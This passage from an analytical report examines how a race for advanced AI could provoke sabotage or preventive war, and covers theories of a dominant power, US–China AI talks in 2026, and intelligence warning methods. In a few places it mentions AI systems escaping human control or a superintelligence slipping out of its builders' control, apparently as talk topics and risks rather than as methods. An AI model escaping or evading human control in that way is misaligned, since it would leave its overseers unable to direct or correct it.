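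AI has some features of both cases. Satellites can detect data centres, but a state could hide the training of a dangerous model inside one, which makes mistaken attacks more likely. They are less likely to the extent that a large AI industry is hard to destroy and an attack risks nuclear retaliation. For Debs and Monteiro, the worst combination would be a secret project and a way to stop it with little loss to the attacker. Cyberattacks come closer than missiles to offering such a way.

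The same arithmetic suggests that sabotage is much more likely than open war. Suppose a sabotage campaign has an even chance of preventing the rise in A's power, which would reduce B's expected loss by 0.675. If the only downside is the risk of a nuclear war, in which B would lose 3, sabotage is worthwhile if that risk is below 22.5 per cent. If B thinks A has only a one in five chance of becoming dominant, the limit falls to 4.5 per cent. A government might persuade itself that a deniable cyberattack was less risky than that. The most plausible route to war is therefore probably a limited attack that escalates, rather than a decision to start a large war.

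Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One side might secretly break into the other's military networks, and the victim, not knowing how badly it had been weakened, might enter a confrontation that both sides expected to win. War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own territory. Fear about AI would make that existing dispute more dangerous. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

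### Would a quick race be safer?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that if uncertainty causes war, it might be better to end that uncertainty quickly. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when each state is unsure what its rivals can do or intend, and that a faster and more open race could give states a shared understanding of the risks. She also describes AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that might help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

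Miles Brundage, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks speed itself is dangerous. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Kreps and Brundage largely worry about different causes of war. A long, ambiguous race makes it easier for governments to misjudge each other, which is the information problem in Fearon's account. A quick race makes the commitment problem worse, because power shifts further before the weaker side can bargain or adapt. Kreps's argument therefore works best if a quick race leaves the two sides roughly equal. If one side ends up far ahead, greater openness would only help the weaker side see more clearly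 what it stood to lose.

Her argument also requires openness and speed to go together, but competitors usually have reasons to keep secrets. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy and leave less time to make AI safe. They add that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China may feel compelled to join a race if American leaders keep saying that one is under way, so an attempt to shorten the dangerous period could create the rivalry it was meant to end.

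### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which tested how American decision-makers might reason about such a race. RAND ran the scenario six times. It begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

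The players therefore had to judge two technical claims, one from a rival government and one from a company asking for help. They disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster, more aggressive action that would bypass normal government procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely.

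Players who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American AI development or obstructing China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Many of the practical proposals were for speeding up development, such as by investing more, loosening energy regulations and giving companies access to sensitive government data.

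The players started this argument over an intelligence report about a plan, before China had built anything. Because they disagreed about what a Chinese AGI would do, the risk they would accept depended largely on how valuable they believed it would be. This supports the view of Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as on what it can do. But the game, like the cyber exercise, gives little indication of how often such beliefs would lead to war. Nobody played China's leaders, who might have taken the American company's announcement as a reason to act.

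### Demonstrating restraint

The leading country could try to solve the commitment problem by making its promises believable. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They identify two obstacles, which they call the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem. The first is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second is that US intentions may change. A Chinese leader who trusts the current president still has to worry about the next one, and that the prospect of dominance might change either president's intentions.

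Spending money to show good faith does little to reassure China. Suppose the United States would lose 3 units of value in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 10 by exploiting its dominance. A restrained government would spend up to 3 to persuade China not to attack. An aggressive one would spend up to 13, because it would avoid the war and also get its chance to dominate. It would therefore match any payment a restrained government was willing to make, so China learns nothing from the payment. Patell and Guest's signalling model gives the same result for any loss that the United States must bear whatever it does later.

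A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful, because a penalty above 10 would deter even the aggressive government. A penalty that large would be hard to find, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries would have little power to punish a dominant United States.

Patell and Guest suggest holding valuable assets in escrow, leaving them with a third party that can withhold them if the United States breaks its word. The United States could place many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips after a breach. But the United States might use its new power to take them back, and no one knows how many chips would be enough.

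The United States could also try to make its own aggression impossible. Proposals include AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and weapons that fire only after an attack. China would need proof that these limits worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States had no secret systems without them. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse harmful requests reliably. Even a system that did refuse might contribute to ordinary scientific research that someone else turned into a weapon.

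Several simpler measures would provide weaker evidence of restraint. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its AI models are trained to follow, increase oversight of secret weapons programmes, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations expected to last more than a week, so a similar law might not apply to an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over within hours. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead China to think such weapons were close.

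These measures may still be worthwhile because restraint can prevent an attack without removing all of a rival's doubt. In the example in the first section, B would attack if it put its chance of subjugation above 10 per cent, and it put that chance at 12.5 per cent. If restraint lowered the chance that a dominant A would turn on B from 50 to 40 per cent, B's chance of subjugation would fall to 10 per cent and it would hold back. A's promise of restraint might also need to last only a few years, until B caught up. Restraint is thus more useful when rivals are already unsure that the leader will dominate them than when they are convinced that it can and will.

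### Riding out the transition

Another approach is to make both an attack and a sudden lead less rewarding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country moves ahead and to keep American leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

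In the two-period model, better defences for the declining state, B, reduce *p*₂, A's later chance of winning. If B's preparations cut that chance from 95 to 70 per cent, B's loss from waiting falls from 1.35 to 0.6. B then has no reason to fight a war that would cost it 0.3. Unlike a promise of restraint, better defences work even if B expects A to be hostile.

The benefit depends on which country prepares. If the United States is ahead, protecting its own data centres makes a Chinese attack less likely to succeed but does not reduce China's fear of American dominance. China might attack earlier, before the protection was complete. A supporter of MAIM would also object, because sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might accept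 weaker cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was going on.

Rideout would therefore do most to prevent war if China also became confident that it could survive an American lead. The United States cannot build China's defences, but it could avoid treating every Chinese effort to protect its weapons or networks as preparation for an attack. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. The promises would have the weaknesses that Patell and Guest describe, but neither country would have to rely on them for its survival if it could also withstand an attack.

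## Whether one dominant power would unsettle or steady the order

If nobody stops the leading state, it could end up far ahead of the others in AI. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a system with a single great power, which they call unipolar, is peaceful. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether weaker states can catch up and how far nuclear weapons protect them, and AI could change both.

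### What the theories predict

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states combine against the strongest power or build up their own forces, because no authority above them will protect them. He later predicted that American dominance after the Cold War would be brief. Stephen Walt revised the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He found that states balance against threats, so a strong country next door may worry them more than a stronger one across an ocean.

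Supporters of hegemonic stability theory expect a dominant power to keep order. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a country both able and willing to keep markets open and lend in a panic. Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the dominant state sets and enforces the rules, and the danger is greatest when a challenger catches up.

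William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a large enough lead discourages challengers, because they can see that even a coalition would fail. He thought geography also helped the United States, because if China armed itself to match American power, its neighbours would feel threatened first and turn to Washington for help.

Nuno Monteiro agreed that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but in *Unrest Assured* (2011) he expected many other wars. He argued that the leader attacks weaker states that defy it, since they have no great power to protect them, and that smaller states fight each other where the leader stays out. His *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) adds that a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal has less need to match the leader's armies, because the arsenal already ensures its survival.

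| Theory | What it implies for a leader in AI | Assumption that AI might break |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Waltz) | Rivals arm and combine until the lead is gone | Rivals can catch up by pooling their strength |
| Hegemonic stability (Gilpin) | Order while the lead is wide, danger as it closes | The leader gains from supplying order to others |
| Wohlforth | No serious challenge | Everyone can see that the lead is large and lasting |
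| Monteiro | Peace among nuclear powers, war with weaker states | The leader cannot disarm its main rivals |

Countries can combine armies more easily than AI models. If the leader's forces have a strength of 100 and five rivals have 30 each, the rivals can match the leader even if poor coordination wastes a third of their combined strength. But five countries whose models are all seven months behind the leader's are still seven months behind when they form an alliance. They could pool their chips to train a better model, if they could agree on who would control it, or one member could steal the leader's model and share it.

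Wohlforth's argument is weakest when the lead is short or hard to measure. A country decades behind in aircraft carriers may give up, but one that is months behind in AI models has good reason to keep trying. His argument would be much stronger if AI research accelerated and the leader's economy and armed forces also moved far ahead of its rivals'.

Monteiro argues that the nuclear balance matters most. Under subnuclear dominance, China and Russia could tolerate American superiority because they could still deter an invasion. They would lose that reason for restraint if the United States seemed close to a strategic monopoly. A very large lead could therefore be less stable than a moderate one, contrary to what Wohlforth's argument implies.

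Neither balance nor dominance was the norm in older international systems. Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues studied eight such systems over more than 2,000 years in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007) and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered all six of its main rivals by 221 BC, although they had repeatedly formed alliances against it.

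### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States first offered to give up its nuclear monopoly on its own terms. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority, and the Americans would have scrapped their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. Meanwhile, Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, which decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb.

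The atomic monopoly gave Washington surprisingly little power over Moscow. Communists backed by the Soviet Union seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but they could not carry atomic bombs. He supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of forcing a way through by land.

Truman was cautious partly because the United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could drop them. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe, and the American public had just been through a world war. He was also reluctant to use the bomb again.

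Stalin accelerated his nuclear programme and tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples after the test. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the American monopoly was over until they saw more intelligence.

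This record supports Walt's argument better than Waltz's. The Soviet Union armed against the United States, the stronger power, but Western European states joined the United States in NATO in April 1949 because the Soviet army was closer and frightened them more. Dominance in one weapon led to two armed blocs, which did not go to war with each other.

A lead in AI would resemble the American nuclear monopoly if the leading power had a new ability but few weapons that used it. But software is easier to copy than bombs were to build, so the shortage of weapons that restrained Truman might not restrain a leader in cyber operations.

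Rivals might also react more slowly than they did to the atomic bomb. The Modern War Institute's essay notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the bomb's power visible to everyone at once, whereas powerful AI might take years to change much, and air sampling, which can detect a nuclear test, will not reveal that a country has built a superintelligence. Today's openly published models also help followers catch up, and the bomb had no equivalent.

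### American primacy after 1991

The United States used its position after the Cold War far more freely. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 as the Soviet Union was failing, bombed Serbia in 1999 without UN Security Council approval, and invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. By Monteiro's count, it was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. It also protected its allies, patrolled trade routes and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization, much as Kindleberger and Gilpin would have expected a leader to do.

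Cost, casualties and public opinion limited these wars. Nuclear weapons limited the choice of opponents, and the United States did not attack any state that had them. North Korea's government could have concluded from the invasion of Iraq that it needed nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

No military alliance formed to oppose the United States. France, Germany and Russia resisted the Iraq war at the UN, which the political scientist Robert Pape called "soft balancing", but they did not arm together against the Americans. Wohlforth's prediction held up well for about two decades. Then Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, while China built missiles that could keep American ships away from its coast. China paid for them with growth that was helped greatly by the open trade the United States had defended.

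Monteiro's account explains the wars best, and Waltz's prediction looks better after 30 years than it did after ten. But American primacy rested on a huge economy, many allies and the oceans between the United States and its rivals, as well as on technology. Its main potential challengers also could not easily compete, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and China was still poor. A leader in AI today would face a China that manufactures more than the United States does. That leader would probably meet more resistance than the United States did in the 1990s, unless AI first transformed the leader's industry.

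Both cases also involve the same country, a democracy separated from its main rivals by an ocean. They are a poor guide to how states would respond to a dominant China, whose neighbours could not count on distance for protection.

### Coercion without war

A dominant state can get its way with weaker countries by controlling something they need. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a state that controls a central point in a network, such as the international payments system, can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Advanced AI has several such points, because a few companies supply the best models and chips.

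Suppose an ally would lose *L* if the leader cut it off, could recover *r* by switching to another supplier, and thinks there is a probability *q* that the leader would do it. If it considers only these losses, it gives in to a demand costing *D* when

*D* < *q*(*L* − *r*)

If *L* is 10, *r* is 7 and *q* is one half, the leader can demand up to 1.5. An ally with a good downloadable model is in roughly this position. If the leader moves so far ahead that the best substitute recovers only 2 (*r* = 2), the limit rises to 4. A larger lead therefore gives the leader more power over its allies, even if it never threatens to attack them.

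Cyber protection may give a leading power especially effective leverage over its allies. In the earlier example of a fast attacker, the attacker had almost three times as many usable flaws after six months when defenders patched slowly as when they patched quickly. A leading power that delayed an ally's access to its best defensive tools could leave the ally similarly exposed, and could plausibly call the delay a safety precaution.

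The United States already uses access to chips to put pressure on China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that a new Commerce Department rule in November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was developing its own. He thought China's chips were probably many years behind. Even so, China's effort shows the drawback of restricting access, because customers who expect to be cut off look for substitutes.

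China can also retaliate, and few smaller states control anything the United States needs as badly as China's gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that its suspension of a ban on exporting the three materials was due to expire in late November.

Supplying arms gives a leading country power over those that rely on it for defence. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and resumed when Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. In 2026, Trump held back roughly $14 billion in arms for Taiwan, calling the package a "very good negotiating chip", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Taiwan went without the weapons while Washington bargained with Beijing. An ally that depended on American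 AI could lose access in the same way, even if it had done nothing to offend the United States.

### What middle powers can do

Most countries will not build the best AI, but they can choose how much to depend on the country that does. The simplest course is to side with that country and accept its conditions in return for access to its AI. This works well as long as the two governments want the same things, and it may be the only way to get the strongest cyber defences quickly.

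A more cautious government could use the leader's models for most purposes and keep a downloadable one running on its own chips. It would lose some quality, but its hospitals and ministries would keep working if the leader cut off access. But some of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so an American ally might have to accept new security risks and displease Washington to protect itself.

Middle powers could also build their own systems, alone or together. Britain's atomic bomb shows that a determined ally can develop such a capability itself, but the first test came almost six years after the decision to build it. An AI system that took six years to build would probably be obsolete when it was finished, unless progress slowed. Pooling money and chips would help if the countries involved agreed in advance who could use the model in a crisis.

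A few smaller countries have leverage. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, and Taiwan, with its chip factories, could each slow a leading country that mistreated them. But both rely on American military power, so using this leverage would be very risky.

European governments have also started to prepare for a weaker American guarantee in another way. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger French nuclear arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. These measures might discourage an invasion but would not replace a withdrawn AI model.

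Sharing AI with allies can create dangers too. South Korea plans to strike North Korea's nuclear forces with conventional weapons if necessary, and in one scenario from the Modern War Institute's essay, it gains far better tools for tracking them. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. A leading power that shared its best sensors with South Korea to protect it might therefore make a Korean crisis more dangerous, and would have to restrain South Korea as well as deter North Korea.

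### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies should hold the lead in AI together. They would secure their supply chains, build powerful AI quickly and limit their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to other countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would have less hope of winning and more reason to accept the same offer. Amodei hopes that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies remain dominant.

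The plan combines Wohlforth's reasoning with hegemonic stability theory. The coalition would be too strong to challenge and would give outsiders a reason to accept its leadership. It would also be easier to sustain than a lead held by the United States alone, because the allies would add their own output and the coalition would control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the idea in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If that remains true, the coalition could build one first and still lose control of it. A slower effort would leave more time to solve the problem, but it might give up the lead the plan depends on.

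Another difficulty is that the proposal openly aims to make resistance hopeless for China, which could strengthen the case in Beijing for sabotage or preventive war. The offer of shared benefits might ease China's fears if it believed it would be secure after accepting. Russia's history is discouraging, because it kept its nuclear weapons after losing its superpower rank in 1991 and still later went to war against the order that its weakness had made possible.

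The coalition could also fail its own members. The United States would control most of the leading models, so the other members would depend on American companies and elections. Trump's treatment of the arms package for Taiwan shows how a president can bargain with a partner's security. Amodei runs one of those companies and could profit from government demand and restrictions on Chinese competitors. His interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask who would enforce the coalition's promises.

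Spreading control could make those promises more credible. If several members hosted large numbers of chips and each could stop the coalition's models from running on its territory, no single government could easily use the models for conquest. But these vetoes could also paralyse the coalition in a war, and its strongest member might refuse to grant them.

### Arms control and US–China talks in late 2026

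If one power suddenly moved ahead, frightened governments would need reliable information about its forces and a way to talk to it. Nuclear agreements provide less of both than they used to. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China still wants the two larger nuclear powers to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits.

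The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, remains in force. Its review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreement, as the previous two did in 2015 and 2022. According to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*, negotiators had already removed from the draft a call for talks on a successor to New START and all expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, describes wider divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

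A government that thought AI had made its ally's nuclear guarantee worthless would have a strong reason to build its own bomb. The treaty would still forbid this, but a treaty whose members cannot agree on a joint statement may have less influence on that decision.

The Shenzhen summit between Trump, Xi and Putin did little to fill the gap. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no weapons limits or dates and does not mention AI. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

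The United States and China have made more progress on talking about AI itself. In September, they agreed to set up a dialogue and a separate channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

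Reports differ on when the AI talks between the United States and China begin. Yeni Şafak reported that the first talks would take place in November. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, counts a September meeting led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the first session and dates the next to 27 November. It adds that the two governments were preparing the November session through their trade consultations. A trade dispute could therefore disrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

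The US-China channel for AI incidents could help in a case like RAND's cyber exercise, where nobody knew whether Beijing had ordered the attacks or lost control of its AI. China could at least deny responsibility quickly, though Washington might not believe the denial. The White House announced the channel without saying when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

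The reported understanding on military AI is even vaguer. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning military operations.

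The evidence therefore confirms that both sides share a general principle, but only the American side has publicly described a military commitment. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one person's approval covered the whole operation, an army could let AI choose thousands of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

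Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than these results might suggest. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years, and that negotiators could refer to commercial testing standards that are already partly public. The point about slow adoption is convincing for new command systems, which take years to build and test, but less so for cyber operations, where adoption can be much faster than diplomacy.

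## How early warning works and why it fails

A government can defend itself against a rival's lead in AI, or negotiate about it, only if it notices the lead in time. Intelligence services try to spot danger early with a method called indications and warning, which they developed mainly to detect preparations for military attack. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that governments increasingly need warning about new technologies too, because once a technology is in use it may be too late to shape it or prepare for its effects.

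American intelligence services began listing warning signs in the late 1940s, mainly because of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. After North Korea surprised them by attacking South Korea in June 1950, they set up a Watch Committee that met at least once a week and lasted 25 years. Cynthia Grabo, who researched and wrote for the committee throughout its existence, explained the method in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) and in a later book, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

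### The method

Analysts start with competing hypotheses about what a rival is doing, such as that it is preparing to attack. In May 2024, for example, China held a large military exercise around Taiwan. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that governments could plausibly read the exercise as a political signal, a show of force or preparation for war.

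The analysts then work out what each explanation would require. An invasion of Taiwan would need troops aboard landing ships, large stocks of fuel and ammunition near the coast, and hospitals ready for thousands of wounded. A political signal would need only publicity and some visible ships and aircraft. Warships at sea fit both explanations, so counting them does little to show which is right, but blood supplies moving to coastal hospitals would suggest an invasion.

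Analysts also have to judge a rival's capability separately from its intentions. Capability depends on troops, fuel and weapons. Intentions depend on the rival's goals and its willingness to take risks, and the political signs of these are easy to fake. Most observers correctly took Germany's pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 as a sign of war, but Japan avoided any political move that might have given away its plan to attack Pearl Harbor. Grabo thinks a sudden, massive build-up beyond what defence requires is itself evidence of intention, because governments rarely accept such disruption in a crisis unless they expect to use force.

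It helps to decide in advance which signs will lead to which response. Grabo observes that people more readily accept evidence that fits their existing views, and that analysts who have put an opinion in print are very reluctant to change it. A written threshold makes it harder for analysts to explain away a worrying sign, and for a frightened minister to treat an ordinary event as proof of an attack.

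A useful indicator is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others, appears early enough for a response, can be observed, and is hard to fake. Few signs have all these qualities. Research that might lead to a weapon appears early but usually has other explanations. A missile crew loading fuel is far less ambiguous but may leave only minutes to respond. Speeches are easy to observe but also very easy to fake.

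### How much a sign should change an estimate

Suppose analysts think there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is secretly preparing an attack. They then see a sign that appears in 80 per cent of cases when a country is preparing an attack and in 10 per cent of cases when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, 20 would be dangerous, and 16 of those would show the sign. The other 980 would be harmless, but 98 of them would show it too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after seeing the sign is

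16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14 per cent

A second, independent sign of the same quality would appear in 12.8 of the 16 dangerous situations and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones. If the analysts see both signs, the probability of danger rises to 12.8 / (12.8 + 9.8), or about 57 per cent.

| How often the sign appears in dangerous cases | How often it appears in harmless cases | Probability of danger after seeing it, starting from 2% |
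|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 2% |
| 80% | 40% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 1% | 62% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 80% |

A sign that only one attacker in five shows can be an excellent indicator of attack if harmless countries almost never show it. But analysts who rely on it alone would miss four out of five attacks.

Signs that fail to appear are also evidence. If analysts watch 20 independent signs, each with an 80 per cent chance of appearing when a rival is preparing an attack and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, they should expect to see about 16 if it is preparing one and two if it isn't. If two appear, an analyst who counts only those two would put the chance that the rival is preparing an attack at 57 per cent. Counting the 18 missing signs as well would bring it down to practically zero.

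The calculation also changes if the signs share a source. If a second report repeats the first, it will appear whether or not the danger is real, so the probability stays at 14 per cent. Two reports can also share part of their evidence, such as a blurred satellite photograph. If the second report also warns of danger half the time when the first was a false alarm, and 90 per cent of the time when the first was correct, it raises the probability only to 23 per cent. Grabo calls the repetition of one story through apparently independent sources "false confirmation", and considers it a constant hazard.

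For AI, the numbers that go into Bayes' rule are largely guesses, because no state has ever become dominant through AI, so nobody can count how often each sign preceded dominance. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With a starting estimate of 0.2 per cent instead of 2, the two independent signs would raise the probability to only 11 per cent; with 10 per cent, they would raise it to 88. Bayes' rule is still useful because it makes analysts weigh each piece of evidence separately, which shows them where they disagree.

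### When to act on a warning

A warning has no effect until somebody acts on it. National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, therefore defines warning as communicating a threat in order to prompt a response. A threat does not have to be likely to prompt one. Grabo thinks that an estimate of even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the Navy to disperse its fleet.

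A modest precaution is justified at a much lower probability than a war is, so an estimate of 14 per cent might justify dispersing a fleet but not launching a pre-emptive attack. But precautions can make a crisis worse, because the rival may see them as preparations for war. RSIS recommends asking whether others can see a response, whether the government can reverse it, and whether it creates commitments or closes off later options. By these tests, ordering more satellite photographs is much safer than mobilising an army.

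Frequent false alarms make people stop listening. In the winter of 1939–40, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Many of the warnings were correct when informants sent them, but each postponement made the next warning less believable. Neither France nor the Netherlands had alerted its forces when Germany attacked on 10 May 1940.

Grabo blames most warning failures on poor analysis rather than a lack of information. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, American agencies knew that Egypt and Syria were massing troops but thought an attack unlikely. Batchelder, in *Combating Surprise*, quotes the official post-mortem's verdict that the agencies' analysis was "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Warning can also fail only in part, as when a government expects an attack but misjudges its date, so Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, places warnings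 on a spectrum from full success to complete failure.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Six weeks later it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy and other politicians warned of a "missile gap", which Kennedy made an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

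The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed most of the suspected launch sites, the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had about four launch pads for these missiles, and the United States had several times as many missiles ready.

The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make, and many of their readers treated this as a forecast of how many they would make. Soviet leaders chose to build very few and wait for a better missile, because their first one took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch pad that was easy to bomb. Meanwhile, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out rockets like sausages. Institutional interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles,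 generally gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

American U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country. How much a failed search should reassure analysts depends on how thorough it was. If analysts think there is an even chance that a large force exists, and the search had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers their estimate to 44 per cent. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, the estimate falls to 9 per cent. The satellites settled the argument because they covered much more of the country.

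By then the fear of a gap had helped speed up American missile programmes, and the Kennedy administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after it knew that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev's boasts had left him facing a larger American arsenal, which was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. Governments could exaggerate a rival's AI in the same way, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan of an analysis in The National Interest. The comparison is a good one because companies and armed forces that want money for AI also benefit from high estimates of a rival's progress.

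### RYaN

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered a worldwide search for signs of these preparations. The programme's name, RYaN, came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. Moscow told the London office to watch for lights on late in government buildings, unusual numbers of cars outside the Ministry of Defence, and a rise in the price paid to blood donors. These were poor indicators because British blood donors were unpaid and lights can also be on late before a budget. The KGB had not properly established how many lights were on during an ordinary week.

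According to Gordievsky, many officers abroad did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them and an empty report would have looked lazy. Headquarters took the reports as evidence and asked for more. The reports came from different cities but were not independent, because the same order had produced them all. The programme also gave officers little reason to report signs that the West was behaving normally.

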